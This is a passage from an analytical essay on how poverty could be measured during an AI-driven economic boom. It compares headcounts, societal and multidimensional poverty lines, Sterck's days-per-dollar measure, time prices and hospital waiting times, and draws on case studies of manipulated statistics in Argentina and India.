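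James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed a family of measures in 1984 that can meet Sen's objections. With *z* for the floor, *n* for the number of households and *x*ᵢ for the consumption of each household below the floor:

P = (1/n) × Σ ((z − xᵢ) / z)^α

When α is 0, this is the headcount rate. When α is 1, it is the average shortfall, which triples when owners keep the gains. The $5 transfer leaves the average shortfall at 16 percent, because one household's loss equals the other's gain. When α is 2, larger shortfalls get more weight, and the transfer raises the result from 0.080 to 0.128. The squared version is the best poverty measure of the three, but hardly anyone outside economics could say what 0.128 means.

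A headcount also gives officials a reason to help people just under the line first. If top earners have taken the gains and a minister has $10 a day to spend, the minister can lower the count by giving $5 to the second-poorest household, which brings it up to the floor. The poorest household needs $15, so giving it all $10 would not change the count.

It is hard to say how often governments act on this incentive. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* reports that average consumption among the extreme poor rose only from $1.80 to $1.95 a day between 1990 and 2026, while the world average rose from $13 to $22. People whose consumption rises above $3 a day leave the group, so the average for those who remain can never exceed $3. Extreme poverty has also become concentrated in African countries with slow growth. The figures are therefore not clear evidence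 that governments neglect the very poorest. Publishing the average shortfall next to the headcount would weaken the incentive, and measures without a poverty line, such as the average time people need to earn a dollar, avoid it.

Headcounts also depend on how statisticians estimate consumption between surveys. The World Bank takes each country's latest survey and raises everyone's consumption at the same rate, using growth in the national accounts. If the five households were last surveyed before output doubled, statisticians using this method would put the poorest household at 40 in all three outcomes and count nobody below the floor. Until the next survey, their figures would show shared gains because they had assumed that everyone's consumption grew at the same rate.

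### Fixed floors and moving floors

A floor that only follows prices falls behind the median as incomes grow, as the official US poverty line has. Government economists set the line in the 1960s at three times the cost of a minimum food budget. The line was then about half of the median family's income, and today it is roughly 30 percent. Such a floor loses half its value relative to the median in 35 years if all incomes grow 2 percent a year, and in about seven years if they grow 10 percent. After output doubled, a floor of $25 would be met even if the five households received $26, $27, $28, $29 and $890, which would leave three of them much poorer than before.

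Pritchett and Viarengo, in *Raising the bar*, make a similar complaint about the World Bank's line. Only 2.8 percent of Indonesians are below it, so Indonesia can appear to have nearly solved poverty. They propose an additional line of $21.50 a day in 2017 prices, ten times the World Bank's and roughly where they think an extra dollar begins to matter much less. By that standard, 97.5 percent of Indonesians are poor. The argument against calling poverty solved is sound, but the higher line is not much use for tracking progress in poor countries. In Pakistan, 99.5 percent of people are below it, and most of their incomes could double without changing the count.

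The alternative is a floor that rises with typical incomes. The World Bank publishes one, the societal poverty line, and the UN panel included it among its 31 indicators. In 2017 dollars, the formula in the World Bank's *Societal poverty measures in the Poverty and Inequality Platform (PIP)* is:

Societal poverty line = the larger of $2.15 and $1.15 + 0.5 × median consumption or income

The line rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar of median income and is never below the extreme poverty line. In 2019 about 9 percent of the world's population was in extreme poverty and 28 percent in societal poverty. Treating the five-household incomes as 2017 dollars gives these results:

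| | Before | Owners keep the gains | A dividend shares them | Top earners take them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | $70 | $80 | $140 | $40 |
| Societal poverty line | $36.15 | $41.15 | $71.15 | $21.15 |
| Households below it | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The societal line does better than the fixed floor when owners keep the gains, because the count of poor households rises from one to two. The dividend result is harder to defend, because the poorest household still counts as poor, by $1.15, even though its income has risen from $20 to $70. When top earners take the gains, the line drops by $15 because the middle household has become poorer. If the second-poorest household had ended up with $22 instead of $20, it would not have counted as poor, despite losing nearly half its income.

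The number of people below a relative poverty line can fall even when poor families are no better off. In Britain, where the main relative line is 60 percent of median income, the number of children in poverty fell by 300,000 in 2010–11, largely because the median fell after the financial crisis.

With a moving floor, someone who hears that poverty has risen can't tell whether the poor have less or the middle has more. Publishing counts for both a fixed and a moving floor solves most of the problem. If the fixed-floor count falls while the moving-floor count rises, the poor are gaining, but more slowly than the middle. A legislature could also keep a fixed floor and commit to revising it every ten years, or more often if growth is very fast.

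### A floor in kind

A multidimensional poverty index replaces the money line with a list of things that every household should have. The global version, launched in 2010, uses Alkire and Foster's counting method. Its ten indicators are grouped into health, education and living standards, and each group gets a third of the weight, split equally among its indicators. The health indicators are nutrition and child deaths, and the education indicators are years of schooling and school attendance. Living standards covers cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and basic possessions. A household is poor if its weighted deprivations add up to at least a third. The index is the share of people who are poor multiplied by the average weighted share of deprivations they suffer, so it falls when a poor family gets clean water, even if the family remains poor.

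Poverty by this measure recently rose for the first time in 15 years, to 1.2 billion people, according to dpa-AFX's *Number Of People Living In Poverty Has Risen To 1.2 Bln* (2026). The measure doesn't use a price index, so it is harder to distort with false inflation figures. It can also register public services that a consumption survey misses. An opinion article, Hindustan Times' *A richer measure of poverty* (2026), notes that toilets, electricity connections and schools can lower the index without any observable change in household income. The article presents this as a strength, and it mostly is, but a family still has a toilet and wiring just after its breadwinner loses his job, so the index would be slow to show the first effects of automation on pay.

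The cut-off of a third creates the same incentive as a money line. Consider a family with an undernourished child, no proper toilet and a wood fire for cooking, whose only listed possession is a radio. Its deprivation score is exactly a third, so it counts as poor. If it buys a second-hand phone, it no longer counts as deprived of basic possessions. Its score falls to 28 percent and it leaves the poverty count, although the child is still undernourished.

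Almost every household in a rich country would pass these tests. Alkire and colleagues therefore propose a second global index with higher standards, and indices that each country defines for itself. To track the effects of AI, a rich country might include in its index secure housing, access to a doctor and protection from debts people can't repay.

### Argentina's false inflation figures

In January 2007 Argentina's government took control of the consumer price index. Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of domestic trade, had demanded the names of the shops where the statistics institute collected prices, though the law kept those names confidential. Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the index, refused. The government removed her, and the institute reported inflation of 1.1 percent for the month, about half what her team had calculated. The government had a financial motive, because it owed more on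 much of its debt when the index rose.

The false figures continued for years. Alberto Cavallo collected supermarket prices online and found inflation of about 20 percent a year between 2007 and 2011, when the official rate was about 8 percent. In 2011 the government fined private economists, including Bevacqua, for publishing their own estimates. Opposition members of Congress then began announcing an average of the private estimates, because parliamentary immunity protected them. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina, the first time it had censured any country over its data.

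The official poverty line was the cost of a basket at the institute's prices. Wages rose roughly in line with true inflation while the poverty line rose with the false official figure, so each year more people rose above the line on paper. With true inflation of 20 percent a year and official inflation of 8 percent, the line would be worth 53 percent of its proper value after six years. For the five households, that would be like lowering the floor from $25 to $13, which would remove the poorest household from the initial count.

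Argentina's official poverty rate fell from 26.9 percent in late 2006 to 4.7 percent in the first half of 2013. Some of the decline was real, because employment and pay had been recovering from the 2001 crisis. But researchers at the Catholic University of Argentina put the 2013 rate at about 25 percent. The national statistics institute introduced a more credible price index in January 2014 and then stopped publishing poverty figures. The economy minister, Axel Kicillof, defended the halt in 2015 by calling the number of poor people a stigmatising measure. A few months later, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner told a UN meeting in Rome that poverty was below 5 percent.

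A new government rebuilt the institute, which in September 2016 reported a poverty rate of 32.2 percent. That figure also used a more generous basket, so the 27-point difference from 2013 overstates the effect of the false prices. In 2024 a court gave Moreno a suspended prison sentence over the affair.

The price index was enough to distort the count, without anyone changing answers in the household survey. Outsiders found the problem because anyone can collect prices. A survey that a government refuses to release is much harder to check.

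### India's withheld survey

India's statistics office surveyed household consumption in 2017–18, shortly after the government had abruptly withdrawn most banknotes and introduced a new national sales tax. In November 2019 the newspaper *Business Standard* published leaked results. Adjusted for inflation, average monthly spending per person had fallen by 3.7 percent since 2011–12, the first fall in decades, and by 8.8 percent in the countryside. The government announced the same day that it would not release the survey, citing poor data quality. More than 200 academics asked it to publish the data. Earlier that year, two members of the National Statistical Commission had resigned over a delayed report on unemployment, which the government published only after the general election.

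The quality concerns may have been partly justified, since the survey's results diverged from other data on production. But the government withheld the raw data along with the report, so nobody could check. With no official survey after 2011, researchers had to estimate poverty from other sources. The Center for Global Development noted that two studies published within a day of each other estimated extreme poverty in 2019, one at 5 percent and the other at over 10 percent.

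Interviewers had traditionally asked what a household consumed over the past 30 days. In the next survey, for 2022–23, they asked about perishable food over the past 7 days and some infrequent purchases over the past year. People forget less over a week, so they report more food. Brookings' *India eliminates extreme poverty* describes the newer method as standard in other countries. The 2011–12 survey had tried both methods, and according to Data for India's *Changes in the World Bank's measurement of poverty in India*, using the newer one lowered that year's extreme poverty rate from 23 to 16 percent.

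The World Bank applied the new recall method to both years, so recall periods alone cannot explain the decline it found. At the $3.00 line, the poverty rate fell from 27.1 percent in 2011–12 to 5.3 percent in 2022–23. Outlook India's *World Bank* (2026) reports a later estimate of 2.6 percent for 2023. But interviewers in the new survey also visited each household three times instead of once, and the statistics office changed how it chose the sample. The India Forum's *What Lies Behind the World Bank's Estimates of Low Poverty and Inequality* cites seven assessments that found the new data unsuitable for comparison with earlier rounds. The India Forum's *The Great Indian Poverty Debate* shows estimates for 2022–23 ranging from 2.4 to 26.4 percent, though they do not all use the same line.

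The Center for Global Development's *India Has Reduced Poverty. The Question Is* reasonably concludes that poverty in India has fallen, but that the redesign makes it hard to know by how much, and other data suggest a smaller decline. Mahapatra (2026), in *238 million Indians are multidimensionally poor*, reports a multidimensional count about six times the number of Indians below $3.00 a day.

The change of method was probably an improvement, and there is little sign that anyone made it to flatter the government. Suppressing the 2017–18 survey did more damage, because without its data researchers can't see whether poverty rose before it fell.

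### Free AI services as consumption

AI might soon give a poor family a good tutor, medical advice and professional software at no charge, but household surveys record a free service as zero spending unless statisticians assign it a value.

There is a case for assigning a value to free AI services. Suppose a family pays $5 a day for a tutor, switches to a free AI tutor that is just as good, and spends the $5 on better food. The survey shows no change in the family's total spending, but the family is better off. Official statistics already include values for some things that people get without paying. National accounts include the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their homes. India's 2022–23 survey included values for free grain from the state and for free laptops, tablets and phones, but not for free schooling or health care. Surjit Bhalla, Karan Bhasin and Arvind Virmani had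 earlier lowered India's estimated poverty rate significantly by counting subsidised food, as the Center for Global Development explains.

A free chatbot is much harder to value than grain, which has a market price. Economists have valued free services by the price of a paid substitute, the cost of providing the service, and the advertising revenue it brings in. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers instead asked people how much money they would need to give up a service for a time, and in some experiments paid them to do so. In 2017 the median American in their survey wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year. The official US poverty line for a single person was then about $12,500, so counting the value of search engines as consumption would have put any single person with the median valuation above the line, whatever their income.

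Estimates for AI are smaller but still large enough to matter. In 2025 Collis and Brynjolfsson reported that American users of generative AI would need to be paid an average of $98 to give it up for a month. That is about $3.20 a day, slightly more than the World Bank's poverty line. Valuing it instead at the price of a similar service, a $20 monthly subscription, gives 66 cents a day. The two methods differ by a factor of about five, and a poor person in Malawi might not value the service as much as an American does.

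The larger figures also include consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The rest of a poverty count leaves this surplus out and values food at its shop price, even though no sum would compensate people for going without food. Adding the surplus from software to the price of food therefore makes software look far more important than it is to a family that is short of both.

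Suppose a household spends $20 a day, all of it on food and rent, and the floor is $25, the price of a basic basket of food and rent. If statisticians value the household's free AI services at $8, its consumption rises to $28 and it is no longer counted as poor, though it still can't afford the basket. The simplest way to prevent this error is to add the same services to the basket, which raises the floor to $33 and leaves the household still $5 short. Poor countries followed this principle when better surveys recorded more consumption. The World Bank explains that when the measure of consumption changes, the national poverty standard has to change with it.

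American statisticians have faced the same problem with health insurance. Richard Burkhauser and colleagues counted taxes, in-kind benefits and insurance provided by employers and the government, and found that poverty by a fixed 1963 standard had fallen from 19.5 percent to 1.6 percent by 2019. The official rate was 10.5 percent. Their measure fairly reflects how much the government and employers provide, but families cannot pay rent with insurance. In some of its experimental measures, the Census Bureau counted public health insurance only to the extent that it freed up money a family could otherwise have spent on care. A family that could not cover basic food and housing got no credit for the insurance. The same rule would work well for AI. It would credit the family that stopped paying a tutor with $5 but add nothing to the consumption of a family that could never afford one, though that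 family's children might learn more, which should show up in education statistics.

Free services can also lower the count through the price index, even if no one assigns them a value. Suppose the average household spends 20 percent of its budget on tutoring, medical advice and software, and AI cuts their prices by 90 percent. The prices of food, rent and everything else rise by 10 percent. The overall index falls by 10 percent, and a floor tied to it drops from $25 to $22.50. A household that spends $24 a day on food and rent alone is now above the floor, although its money buys 9 percent less than before. Tying the floor to a separate price index for the goods in the basket would prevent this.

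A government under pressure could combine these effects on purpose. It could cut a household's cash benefit by $2 a day and offer a free AI service that its own statisticians value at $8 a day. The household on $20 would then have $18 for food and rent, but its recorded consumption would be $26. To guard against this, a statistical office could publish a second headcount that leaves out all free services and counts the people who cannot afford basic food and housing.

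## How long it takes to earn a dollar or to pay for a service

The Oxford economist Olivier Sterck has proposed a poverty measure that doesn't use a poverty line. *How Many Days to Get a Dollar?* (Sterck 2025) defines a person's poverty as one divided by their daily income, which is the number of days it takes them to get one dollar. Someone with half of another person's income is therefore twice as poor. Average poverty is the mean of these figures across the whole population.

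### Average poverty

With *n* people and daily incomes *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the formula is:

P = (1/n) × Σ (1 / yᵢ)

Dividing 1 by an income in dollars per day gives the number of days it takes to get a dollar, and multiplying that by 1,440 converts it to minutes. Someone with $10 a day gets a dollar every 144 minutes, and someone with $100 a day gets one every 14.4 minutes. The average of these two times is about 79 minutes, although a person with their mean income of $55 a day would need only about 26.

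In an article that Columbia Gorge News republished, Sterck explains that these minutes are ordinary time, not working time, and apply to people of any age, employed or not. Income includes pay, government benefits and other money, shared equally within the family. An employee on $30 an hour earns a dollar in two minutes of work. If she works 40 hours a week and supports three other people, each of the four has about $43 a day and gets a dollar every 34 minutes.

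Using World Bank data for 218 countries, Sterck finds that the global average time needed to earn a dollar fell by 55 percent between 1990 and 2024, from just under half a day to about five hours. Most of the improvement came from East Asia. An extract from one of his articles on the website of Oxford's Refugee Studies Centre gives national figures for 2024: a full day in the Democratic Republic of Congo, 12 hours in Haiti, 2 hours in China and 25 minutes in Switzerland.

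The American figure has attracted the most attention. Yanatma, in *A new way to measure poverty shows the US falling behind Europe*, reports these results from Sterck:

| Minutes to get $1 | 1990 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 43 | 63 |
| United Kingdom | 51 | 34 |
| France | 42 | 31 |
| Germany | 34 | 26 |

Average income grew by a little over 1 percent a year in all four countries, so growth can't explain why average poverty rose in the United States and fell in the three European countries. Sterck explains the difference by expressing average poverty as an inequality ratio divided by mean income. The ratio is the average factor by which people's incomes must be multiplied to reach the mean, so it is 1 if everyone has the same income. It rose by about 2.2 percent a year in the United States, faster than mean income, and was fairly stable in the European countries.

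### The World Bank's Prosperity Gap

The World Bank's Prosperity Gap is the average factor by which incomes must be multiplied to reach $28 a day. It equals average poverty in days multiplied by 28. In the example from the World Bank's *Shared prosperity constitutes both income growth and inequality reduction*, a person with $14 a day has a gap of two and a person with $7 has a gap of four. The global gap is 4.5 in 2026, down from nearly 13 in 1981. Dividing 4.5 by 28 gives an average of 0.16 days, or just under four hours, to earn a dollar.

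The $28 is only a unit, so choosing $10 or $50 instead would change the number but not the ranking of countries or the percentage change over time. This is an advantage over a poverty line. The Bank began with a standard of $25 in 2017 prices, roughly the income of a typical person in a country that is just becoming high-income.

Before adopting the Prosperity Gap, the World Bank tracked income growth among the poorest 40 percent of each country's population. The Bank's *Global Prosperity Gap* gives several reasons for the change. Growth rates for the bottom 40 percent don't combine into a global figure. They mostly reflect people near the top of that group, who have most of its income. They also require two comparable surveys, which only 26 of 80 low- and lower-middle-income countries had in the last edition. Finally, they have to be compared with average growth to tell us anything about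 inequality. The Prosperity Gap needs only one survey, and the global figure is the population-weighted average of the countries' figures.

These are good reasons for an institution that has to report on the whole world, but they are less compelling for tracking an AI boom in one rich country. In the five-household example, the two poorest households are the bottom 40 percent. Their combined income falls by a third when owners keep the gains, rises by 167 percent with the dividend, and halves when top earners take the gains. The old measure gets all three outcomes right, and a few implausibly low incomes in the data would barely affect it.

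The global Prosperity Gap is also almost useless for tracking what AI does inside rich countries. In 2024, people with more than $25 a day made up 20 percent of the world's population but contributed only 2 percent of the gap. Kraay, Lakner and colleagues (2025) find in *Simple Distribution Sensitive Welfare Measures* that the gap shrank by 2.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2019 even though inequality within countries rose slightly. Growth in mean income and shrinking differences between countries outweighed that rise. A government that wants to know how its own citizens are faring needs the national figure.

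The public would probably not understand either version. The Center for Global Development's *What Do We Want Out of Poverty Measures?* (2026) describes days per dollar favorably but notes that people like having a poverty line. In Google's collection of books, mentions of "global poverty" rose together with mentions of "$1 a day", the World Bank's first poverty line. Governments also need thresholds to decide who qualifies for benefits. An "average factor by which incomes must be multiplied" may be simpler than other measures that economists have devised for the purpose, but those measures are complicated.

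### Both bad outcomes in the five-household example

| | Before | Owners keep the gains | A dividend shares them | Top earners take them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest household, minutes per dollar | 72.0 | 144.0 | 20.6 | 144.0 |
| Richest household, minutes per dollar | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Average poverty, in minutes | 29.4 | 44.1 | 11.2 | 53.9 |
| Inequality ratio | 2.0 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 7.5 |
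| Prosperity Gap | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 1.05 |

Average poverty rises in both outcomes where poor households lose income, and falls with the dividend. Median income, Sen's formula and the labour share each miss at least one of those two outcomes.

Gains to the richest household can offset little of other households' losses, because it contributes only 1.1 minutes to the starting average of 29.4. Even if its income became infinite, the average would fall by only 1.1 minutes. The poorest household contributes 14.4 minutes, and losing half its income would add another 14.4.

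This ranking is the same as the one given by Atkinson's adjusted income with the inequality parameter ε set to 2. Dividing 1,440 by those Atkinson figures gives the minutes in the table. Using this measure therefore still involves a judgment about how much inequality should matter, because its formula is equivalent to fixing ε at 2.

Kraay and colleagues, who include Sterck, derive this value by requiring that the measure improve whenever money moves from a richer person to a poorer one, and that it be simple in three ways. A country's figure must be the population-weighted average of the figures for its groups. The unit must be an amount of income or a ratio of two incomes. And the measure may use at most one reference income, such as the $28. They prove that only the Prosperity Gap formula meets all these conditions. So the preference for a simple measure determines how much extra weight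 the poor receive, which is a strange way to make an ethical choice, though the result may still be reasonable.

Sterck surveyed 2,268 members of the public in Kenya, India, South Africa and the United States about how they compare levels of poverty. He also surveyed about 245 experts, who were academics and officials he had invited to his talks. When comparing a person on $1 a day with a person on $3, 58 percent of the public and 45 percent of the experts said the first was three times poorer, which was the most common answer. Respondents also chose between a smaller raise for a poorer person and a larger one for someone less poor. Their choices implied an average ε of 2.41 for the public and 2.11 for the experts.

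The average depended heavily on wording, falling to 1.13 when Sterck told some American participants that taxes would pay for the redistribution. At that value, the outcome in which owners keep the gains counts as a slight improvement. Sterck reasonably thinks such wording mixes dislike of inequality with dislike of taxes and government waste. But any real plan to share the gains from AI would probably involve taxes, so the lower figure may be a better guide to how voters would judge one.

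### A few tiny incomes

Like the Atkinson figure with ε at 2, average poverty is very sensitive to errors in the lowest reported incomes. Someone who reports an income of $0.50 a day needs 2,880 minutes to get a dollar. If one person in a hundred reports that income, they add 28.8 minutes to the national average, which is more than Germany's average of 26 minutes. At $0.25 a day they would add 57.6 minutes, and at zero the average would be infinite.

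Some people in rich countries report incomes this low, often for reasons that have little to do with poverty. A shop owner may have made no profit that year, or a retired couple may be living on savings. Figures for poorer countries mostly avoid the problem because, as Our World in Data's *Prosperity gap* (2026) notes, they usually measure consumption rather than income.

The World Bank bottom-codes very low incomes, replacing every value below a minimum with that minimum. The minimum is 25 cents a day in 2017 prices, or 28 cents in 2021 prices. Statisticians drop negative incomes, because the people who report them are often business owners who had a bad year.

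Yonzan, Nguyen and colleagues argue for this threshold in *Bottom-Coding for the Measurement of Global Poverty and Inequality*, partly on biological grounds. The cheapest diet of starchy staples that supplies 2,330 calories a day costs at least 24 cents in every country. The statistical methods are less consistent, with typical minimums that range from 14 to 50 cents for low-income countries and vary even more for all surveys together. Yonzan and colleagues chose a low value partly to avoid replacing accurate records of very poor people. A threshold of 50 cents would have altered 30 percent of the records in the Democratic Republic of Congo's 2004 survey, compared with 6 percent at 25 cents.

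Bottom-coding moves countries a long way in the rankings. The World Bank's *Bottom coding for global poverty and inequality measurement* compares 46 countries by Prosperity Gap, from richest to poorest:

| | Rank without bottom-coding | Rank with it |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 41 | 6 |
| Austria | 42 | 14 |
| Sweden | 44 | 16 |
| Peru | 36 | 42 |

The most extreme case is Zambia's 1991 survey, where the Prosperity Gap drops from 212 to 33 while mean income changes by less than 1 percent.

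The World Bank describes the effect of bottom-coding on its estimates as very small, which is true of its headcounts and mean incomes but not of average poverty in countries like Norway. The global average hardly depends on the exact threshold, since only 0.02 percent of the 2024 observations are below it. But a correction that moves a country 35 places deserves more scrutiny, particularly because the 25-cent threshold is probably still far too low for rich countries.

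The best evidence for this is a footnote in Yonzan and colleagues' draft on 20 surveys in Eastern Europe that recorded zero income in the lowest percentiles and had consumption data for the same year. In the matching percentiles of the consumption data, the median was $2.64 a day. Having 1 percent of the population at $2.64 a day adds 5.5 minutes to average poverty, compared with 57.6 minutes if the same people are at 25 cents.

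### How much of the American figure is real

Sterck's September 2025 paper gives 85 minutes for the United States in 2024, while his figure for 2025 is 63 minutes. Americans' incomes did not rise by a third in a year, so most of the difference must come from the data or the method. Switching from 2017 to 2021 prices would account for only about a tenth.

A comparison with France suggests that the measure is fragile at the bottom of the income distribution. Yonzan and colleagues compare the lowest incomes in a survey with those expected under the lognormal distribution, a standard approximation to how incomes are spread. Under that distribution, the Gini index determines the inequality ratio. France's Gini index of about 0.31 implies a ratio of 1.4, close to the actual ratio of 1.36 that Kraay and colleagues calculate for 2019. For the United States, a Gini index of about 0.41 implies a ratio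 of 1.8, but the actual ratio is 4.09. At that year's mean income, the implied ratio would give 31 minutes per dollar, while the actual ratio gives 70. More than half of the American figure therefore comes from very low incomes that one would not expect from the country's overall inequality.

Some of those incomes are probably wrong. In a 2021 study, Bruce Meyer, Derek Wu and colleagues linked American survey answers to tax and benefit records. Of the 3.6 million households that had reported less than $2 per person a day in cash, more than 90 percent were not in extreme poverty once the researchers corrected misreported pay and benefits, added non-cash benefits such as food assistance, and allowed for substantial assets. American surveys have also missed a growing share of government benefits, which would make average poverty appear to rise over time even if poor people's incomes had not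 changed.

The rise since 1990 is probably at least partly real, since the welfare reform of 1996 made cash help much harder to get for parents without jobs. Sterck also notes that average poverty fell during the pandemic, when the government sent money to almost everyone, so the measure responds to real changes. The poorest Americans have probably done worse than the poorest Germans, but the data can't support the claim that they are "twice as poor".

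The typical American is not much affected either way. According to Sterck's article in Columbia Gorge News, 56 percent of Americans have less than $80 a day. The person in the middle therefore has a bit less than $80 and gets a dollar about every 20 minutes, not every 63 minutes.

### How cheaply a transfer improves the score

If one American in 200 is at the 25-cent minimum, raising these 1.7 million people to $3 a day would cost about $1.7 billion a year, or roughly 0.005 percent of GDP. It would cut the national figure from 63 minutes to 37, close to Britain's 34. Raising everyone's income by 70 percent would cut the figure by about as much.

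Sterck would presumably reply that this is the purpose of the measure, since an extra dollar does the most good for someone with almost nothing. That is a convincing reason to use it to decide where aid should go, but it is too easily satisfied as a test of whether most people share in a boom. When top earners take the gains, average poverty rises from 29.4 to 53.9 minutes. If the government then took $32 a day from the richest household's $840 and used it to bring the two poorest up to about $31 each, average poverty would return to 29.4 minutes, its level before output doubled. Three of the five households would still be worse off than before, including the middle household, with $40 instead of $70, and the second richest, with $90 instead of $110.

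A statistical office could improve the score without making anyone better off. It could treat incomes near zero as errors and remove them, as it already does with negative incomes, or switch from an income survey to a consumption survey. Either change might be sensible, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether it was made to correct the data or to improve the score. A government that publishes average poverty should fix the minimum in advance and show the result for at least one other minimum. For a rich country, $3 would be a natural second minimum.

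Old surveys are a problem for this measure too. If the five households were last surveyed before output doubled, the World Bank's usual method of updating the survey would halve average poverty to 14.7 minutes in all three outcomes.

### Nordhaus on the price of light

While average poverty is about income in general, a time price is the number of hours someone must work to buy one particular product. It is calculated by dividing the product's price by the hourly wage. If a haircut costs $30 and a worker earns $20 an hour, the haircut's time price is an hour and a half. The price and the wage are both in the same year's money, so there is no need to adjust for inflation. This makes time prices attractive for comparisons over long periods and for countries with unreliable price indices.

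The best-known example is the economist William Nordhaus's work in the 1990s on the history of lighting. He measured the light from a wood fire and an ancient oil lamp himself, and collected data on candles, gas, kerosene and electric bulbs. He then compared how long people had to work to pay for 1,000 lumen-hours, about as much light as a 100-watt bulb gives in 45 minutes. A worker in ancient Babylon would have needed more than 40 hours to earn enough to buy that much light from a sesame-oil lamp. It took about 5.4 hours with candles in 1800 and less than half a second with a compact fluorescent bulb in 1992, a fall by a factor of about 45,000.

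Nordhaus wanted to show that official price indices miss this kind of progress. Statisticians had tracked the prices of candles, lamps and fuel but mostly ignored how much more light each new technology gave for the money. He estimated that conventional methods overstated the rise in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

His lesson applies to AI. If a statistician records a lawyer's hour and a chatbot subscription as unrelated products, the index will miss any change in the price of an answer to a legal question. Such prices are harder to measure than the price of light because legal advice and teaching have no agreed unit like the lumen, which is the same whatever produces it. An AI tutor that explains fractions well but doesn't notice that a child has stopped trying provides only part of the service.

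Light also shows that a large fall in a time price can matter little to a household budget. If a family spends 1 percent of its income on something, making it free raises what the family can buy by about 1 percent. People use more of something when its price falls, as they did with light, so the benefit over two centuries is much larger. Over a few years, though, the budget share is a good first guide to the benefit.

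### The abundance index

Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley's Simon Abundance Index tracks the time prices of 50 commodities, including foods, fuels and metals, and starts at 100 in 1980. It is named after the economist Julian Simon, who won a bet that the prices of five metals would fall during the 1980s. By 2023 the average time price had fallen by 70.4 percent, so an hour of work bought 3.4 times as much. World population had grown to 1.8 times its 1980 level. Tupy and Pooley multiply these two ratios, which gives an index of 609 for 2023.

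Multiplying by population suits their argument that more people bring more ideas and therefore more resources, but it makes the index a poor measure of living standards. If time prices had not changed since 1980, the index would still have risen to 180.

A bigger problem for measuring whether gains are shared is that they derive hourly income from GDP and hours worked, not from what people are paid. Over most of the period this probably makes little difference, because pay and GDP moved roughly together. But in the five-household example, if hours stay the same, output per hour doubles in all three outcomes, so the time price of anything with an unchanged price halves. By this measure, those things become twice as affordable for the middle household in the last outcome, even though it loses 43 percent of its income.

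### Baumol's cost disease

Prices of goods such as light and computers have fallen enormously relative to wages, while those of child care, live music and much of education have not. William Baumol and William Bowen explained why in the 1960s, when they studied the finances of theatres and orchestras. In one of Baumol's examples, a half-hour piece for five horn players takes two and a half hours of labour to perform, and no new technology will reduce that.

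Suppose that everyone earns $20 an hour, and that a concert has 50 listeners who pay only for the musicians' time. The labour costs $50, so a ticket costs $1. Productivity in factories then doubles and wages there rise to $40. The musicians are no more productive than before, but they would leave for the factory if their pay stayed at $20, so it has to rise to $40 too. The ticket now costs $2. Economists call this rise in the price of labour-intensive services Baumol's cost disease.

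The ticket still takes three minutes of work to buy, though. Baumol stressed that a society whose productivity is growing can afford its more expensive services, because the same growth that raises their price also raises incomes. The disease harms people whose pay does not keep up. A cleaner who still earns $20 an hour now has to work six minutes for the ticket.

AI's effect on the cost disease depends on which services it can perform. A good AI tutor would move teaching from the services whose productivity barely grows to those whose productivity grows quickly. Productivity in home care, nursing and repairs might keep growing slowly for longer, and their prices would rise if rising pay elsewhere pulled up the pay of carers and electricians. But if AI displaced large numbers of office workers and many of them looked for work as carers, carers' pay could fall and home care could become cheaper.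 A retired shareholder would benefit from the lower price, while carers would still need the same hours of work to buy an hour of care, and more hours to pay their rent.

### A tutor and the rent

A worker takes home $25 an hour and works 160 hours a month. Her rent is $1,500 a month, and she pays $400 a month for her son's tutor. An AI tutor that works just as well then becomes available for $20 a month. AI doesn't lower her rent, which mostly reflects the scarcity of homes and land in places where people want to live.

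| | Before | AI tutor, same wage | AI tutor, wage falls to $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly pay | $4,000 | $4,000 | $2,400 |
| Hours of work for tutoring | 16 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Hours of work for rent | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Hours for both | 76 | 60.8 | 101.3 |
| Money left for everything else | $2,100 | $2,480 | $880 |

With the same wage, she is clearly better off. She saves $380 a month, or 15 hours of work, unless her rent rises. A 25 percent increase would use up almost all of the saving, and that could happen if people who own shares in AI companies start bidding for the same homes.

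If AI also pushes her wage down to $15, the time price of tutoring still falls by 92 percent, but the time price of rent rises by 67 percent. An index that gave the two items equal weight would show an average fall of 12.5 percent, even though she would have to work a third more hours to pay for the same tutoring and home. To avoid this error, an index has to include rent and weight each item by how much people spend on it.

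If a worker loses her job, her wage is zero and the time price is undefined, whatever weights are used, because it requires dividing by her wage. In practice a statistician would use the average wage of people who still have work, which can make affordability appear to improve when low-paid workers lose their jobs. Suppose five workers earn $20 an hour and five earn $60, so the average is $40 and a rent of $1,500 takes 37.5 hours to earn. If the five earning $20 lose their jobs, the average wage rises to $60 and the time needed to earn the rent falls by a third, to 25 hours, even though half the workers now have no pay.

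Using the median wage would not fix this, because that figure also leaves out the jobless. Dividing by daily disposable income, as Sterck does, would be better because it counts benefits and includes people without work. A statistical office could report how many days of income a month's rent takes for the median person and for someone at the 10th percentile. Tiny incomes would rarely affect either figure, and both would show losses that a time price hides. In the five-household example, a rent of $600 a month takes the middle household 8.6 days of income at the start, 7.5 when owners keep the gains and 15 when top earners take them. It takes the poorest household 30 days at the start and 60 in both bad outcomes, so that household can't pay.

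These figures cover only services that people pay for. An operation in a public hospital that charges nothing has a time price of zero, however long the patient waits for it.

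## Waiting times for hospital treatment in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) does not charge for operations, so when hospitals can't treat everyone at once, patients wait rather than outbid each other. The length of the wait could therefore show something that the income measures miss. If a richer country spends some of its gains on surgeons, or if software lets the same staff treat more people, the wait gets shorter but household disposable income stays the same. A cleaner and a banker who need the same operation should also wait equally long, whatever has happened to their incomes.

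The same wait can cost a cleaner more than a banker. With a painful hip, the banker can probably keep working, while the cleaner may lose her pay. The banker can also pay a private hospital and leave the queue. But a wait measured in weeks is easy to understand, and the NHS publishes its figures about six weeks after the end of each month, much sooner than most data on household incomes.

### What the clock measures

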